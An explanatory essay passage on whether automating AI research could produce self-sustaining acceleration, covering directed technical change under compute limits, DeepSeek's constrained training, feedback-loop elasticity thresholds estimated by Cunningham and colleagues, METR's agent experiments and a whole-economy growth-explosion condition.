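The answer also depends on what researchers look for. Suppose experimental compute stopped growing while the number of researchers kept tripling each year. If researchers account for one third of research effort and the elasticity of substitution is 1, effort would grow by a factor of 3^(1/3), or about 1.44, each year. Algorithmic efficiency would eventually grow at the same rate instead of tripling. This calculation assumes that researchers would keep looking for the same kinds of improvement.

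Compute growth and algorithmic progress might not cause each other. Economists use the term directed technical change for the tendency of firms to develop technologies that suit the inputs they have or expect to have. A lab that plans to train with ten times more compute next year has good reason to look for methods that work well at that scale, but little reason to develop a method that would need a million times more compute than it can afford, since it could not test one.

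Cunningham and colleagues rely on this reasoning when they suggest that labs might turn to improving small runs if compute stopped growing, as university researchers already do to some extent. Their min(A, T) formula rules out this response by assumption.

Peter Barnett expects researchers to respond similarly to limits on compute, by testing ideas on smaller models, stopping unpromising experiments earlier, and favouring innovations that need less compute. He counts the inventions that a cap would have prevented but doesn't account for those that researchers would have made instead, so his count can overstate the effect of a cap.

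DeepSeek is the best-known example. US export controls restricted its access to the most powerful chips, and it trained DeepSeek-V3 with 2.8 million GPU-hours on H800s, a version of the H100 with slower connections between chips. Meta used about 30.8 million H100 GPU-hours for its largest Llama 3.1 model. The shortage probably pushed DeepSeek to save compute. But Josephson notes that its most important innovations work best at large scale, so the restrictions did not lead it to methods suited mainly to small runs. One company during a few years of restrictions is also a poor guide to a worldwide freeze on compute growth, especially because DeepSeek could learn from other labs that were still scaling up.

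### From shares to feedback loops

Cunningham and colleagues replace the division of credit with a different question: if algorithms become one percent more efficient, how much further improvement does that cause? Better algorithms produce more capable AI, which helps researchers find better algorithms. The strength of this loop is the product of the elasticities along it:

return to research × response of research effort to capability × response of capability to algorithms

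If the product is greater than 1, progress speeds up even when the number of researchers and the amount of compute stay constant, which Cunningham and colleagues call self-sustaining acceleration. If the product is less than 1, each round of improvement is smaller than the last.

They take the return to research as 1. For the response of capability to algorithms, they use the slope of Epoch AI's combined capability index against the logarithm of training compute, which is about 6.5. A 1 percent increase in effective compute adds about 0.065 points to a model's score. They have almost no direct evidence on how much research effort responds to capability, so they calculate the response at which the loop would sustain itself. That is 1 ÷ 6.5, or about 15 percent more research effort per point. A 1 percent gain in efficiency would then add 0.065 points, which would raise research effort by 1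 percent and eventually produce another 1 percent gain in efficiency.

Cunningham and colleagues compare two Anthropic models to see how close labs are to the threshold. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when there was no clear evidence that AI helped engineers at all. In a later survey, Anthropic's engineers estimated that Claude made them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9 percent per point, which is below the threshold.

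At 9 percent, the loop has a strength of about 0.56. An initial one percent improvement leads to another 0.56 percent, then 0.32 percent, and so on, for a total of about 2.3 percent. Capital in the national example works the same way, with a loop strength of one third. One percent more output leads to one percent more capital, which adds a third of a percent to output, then a ninth, and so on, for a total of 1.5 percent. The loop through capital therefore enlarges growth from other sources but can't sustain growth by itself.

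The fourfold figure is probably too high, since it comes from employees' impressions, and research includes much besides the tasks that AI speeds up. A separate calculation also suggests that the threshold is some way off. In the model, the response of research effort to capability equals the share of research spending that goes to running AI researchers, multiplied by a number that Cunningham and colleagues put at 0.15 to 0.3. Labs would therefore have to spend at least half of their research budgets on running AI to reach the threshold of 15 percent per point. They think the actual share is still low, although the 0.15 to 0.3 range comes from data that are several years old.

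The return to research could be higher than 1, a figure that assumes algorithmic efficiency triples every year. If efficiency grew 10-fold a year, as Anson Ho estimates when post-training is included, while research effort still tripled, the return would be about 2.1. The threshold would then fall to about 7 percent, below the 9 percent estimate. Faster growth in research effort would raise the threshold again. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used to run AI for internal coding had grown 100-fold in six months.

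The 6.5 may also be too high for this purpose because it comes from scaling compute. If new algorithms need larger runs to produce gains, the true figure is lower and the threshold is higher.

The loop can also strengthen or weaken as labs use more AI. METR had AI agents try to speed up the training of a small language model. The agents found cheap improvements quickly, but their progress levelled off after a few thousand dollars per run, while human contributors kept making progress at about $2,500 for each 1% gain in speed. This evidence comes from one task, and the agents' results come from a single run. But if AI finds the easy improvements and then stalls, the loop would speed up progress only for a while. Cunningham and colleagues instead expect the loop to strengthen across generations of models, because newer models have raised researchers' productivity more than older ones did.

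METR published an assessment of how much AI was accelerating research at Anthropic in November 2026. According to Globaia, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders can't use it to check the 9 percent figure.

All these calculations hold compute constant, although more capable AI also earns revenue that labs can spend on chips. Cunningham and colleagues add loops of this kind to their model but do not estimate them, partly because they expect them to work more slowly. Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2025), in *Is Automating AI Research Enough for a Growth Explosion?*, include both kinds of loop in a model of the whole economy. Using estimates of how quickly research becomes harder in each field, they find that growth would eventually accelerate without limit if

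0.5 × a + b + c + 5 × d > 1

where AI does a fraction a of the tasks in general research, b in producing goods and services, c in software research and d in chip research. The 0.5 already includes the additional capital that higher TFP brings about, as in the 1.5g example. By this formula, AI would have to do all software research to cross the threshold through software alone, but only a fifth of chip research to cross it through chips. The large weight on chips comes from the history of Moore's law, and it would be too high if chips became harder to improve than they have been in the past.
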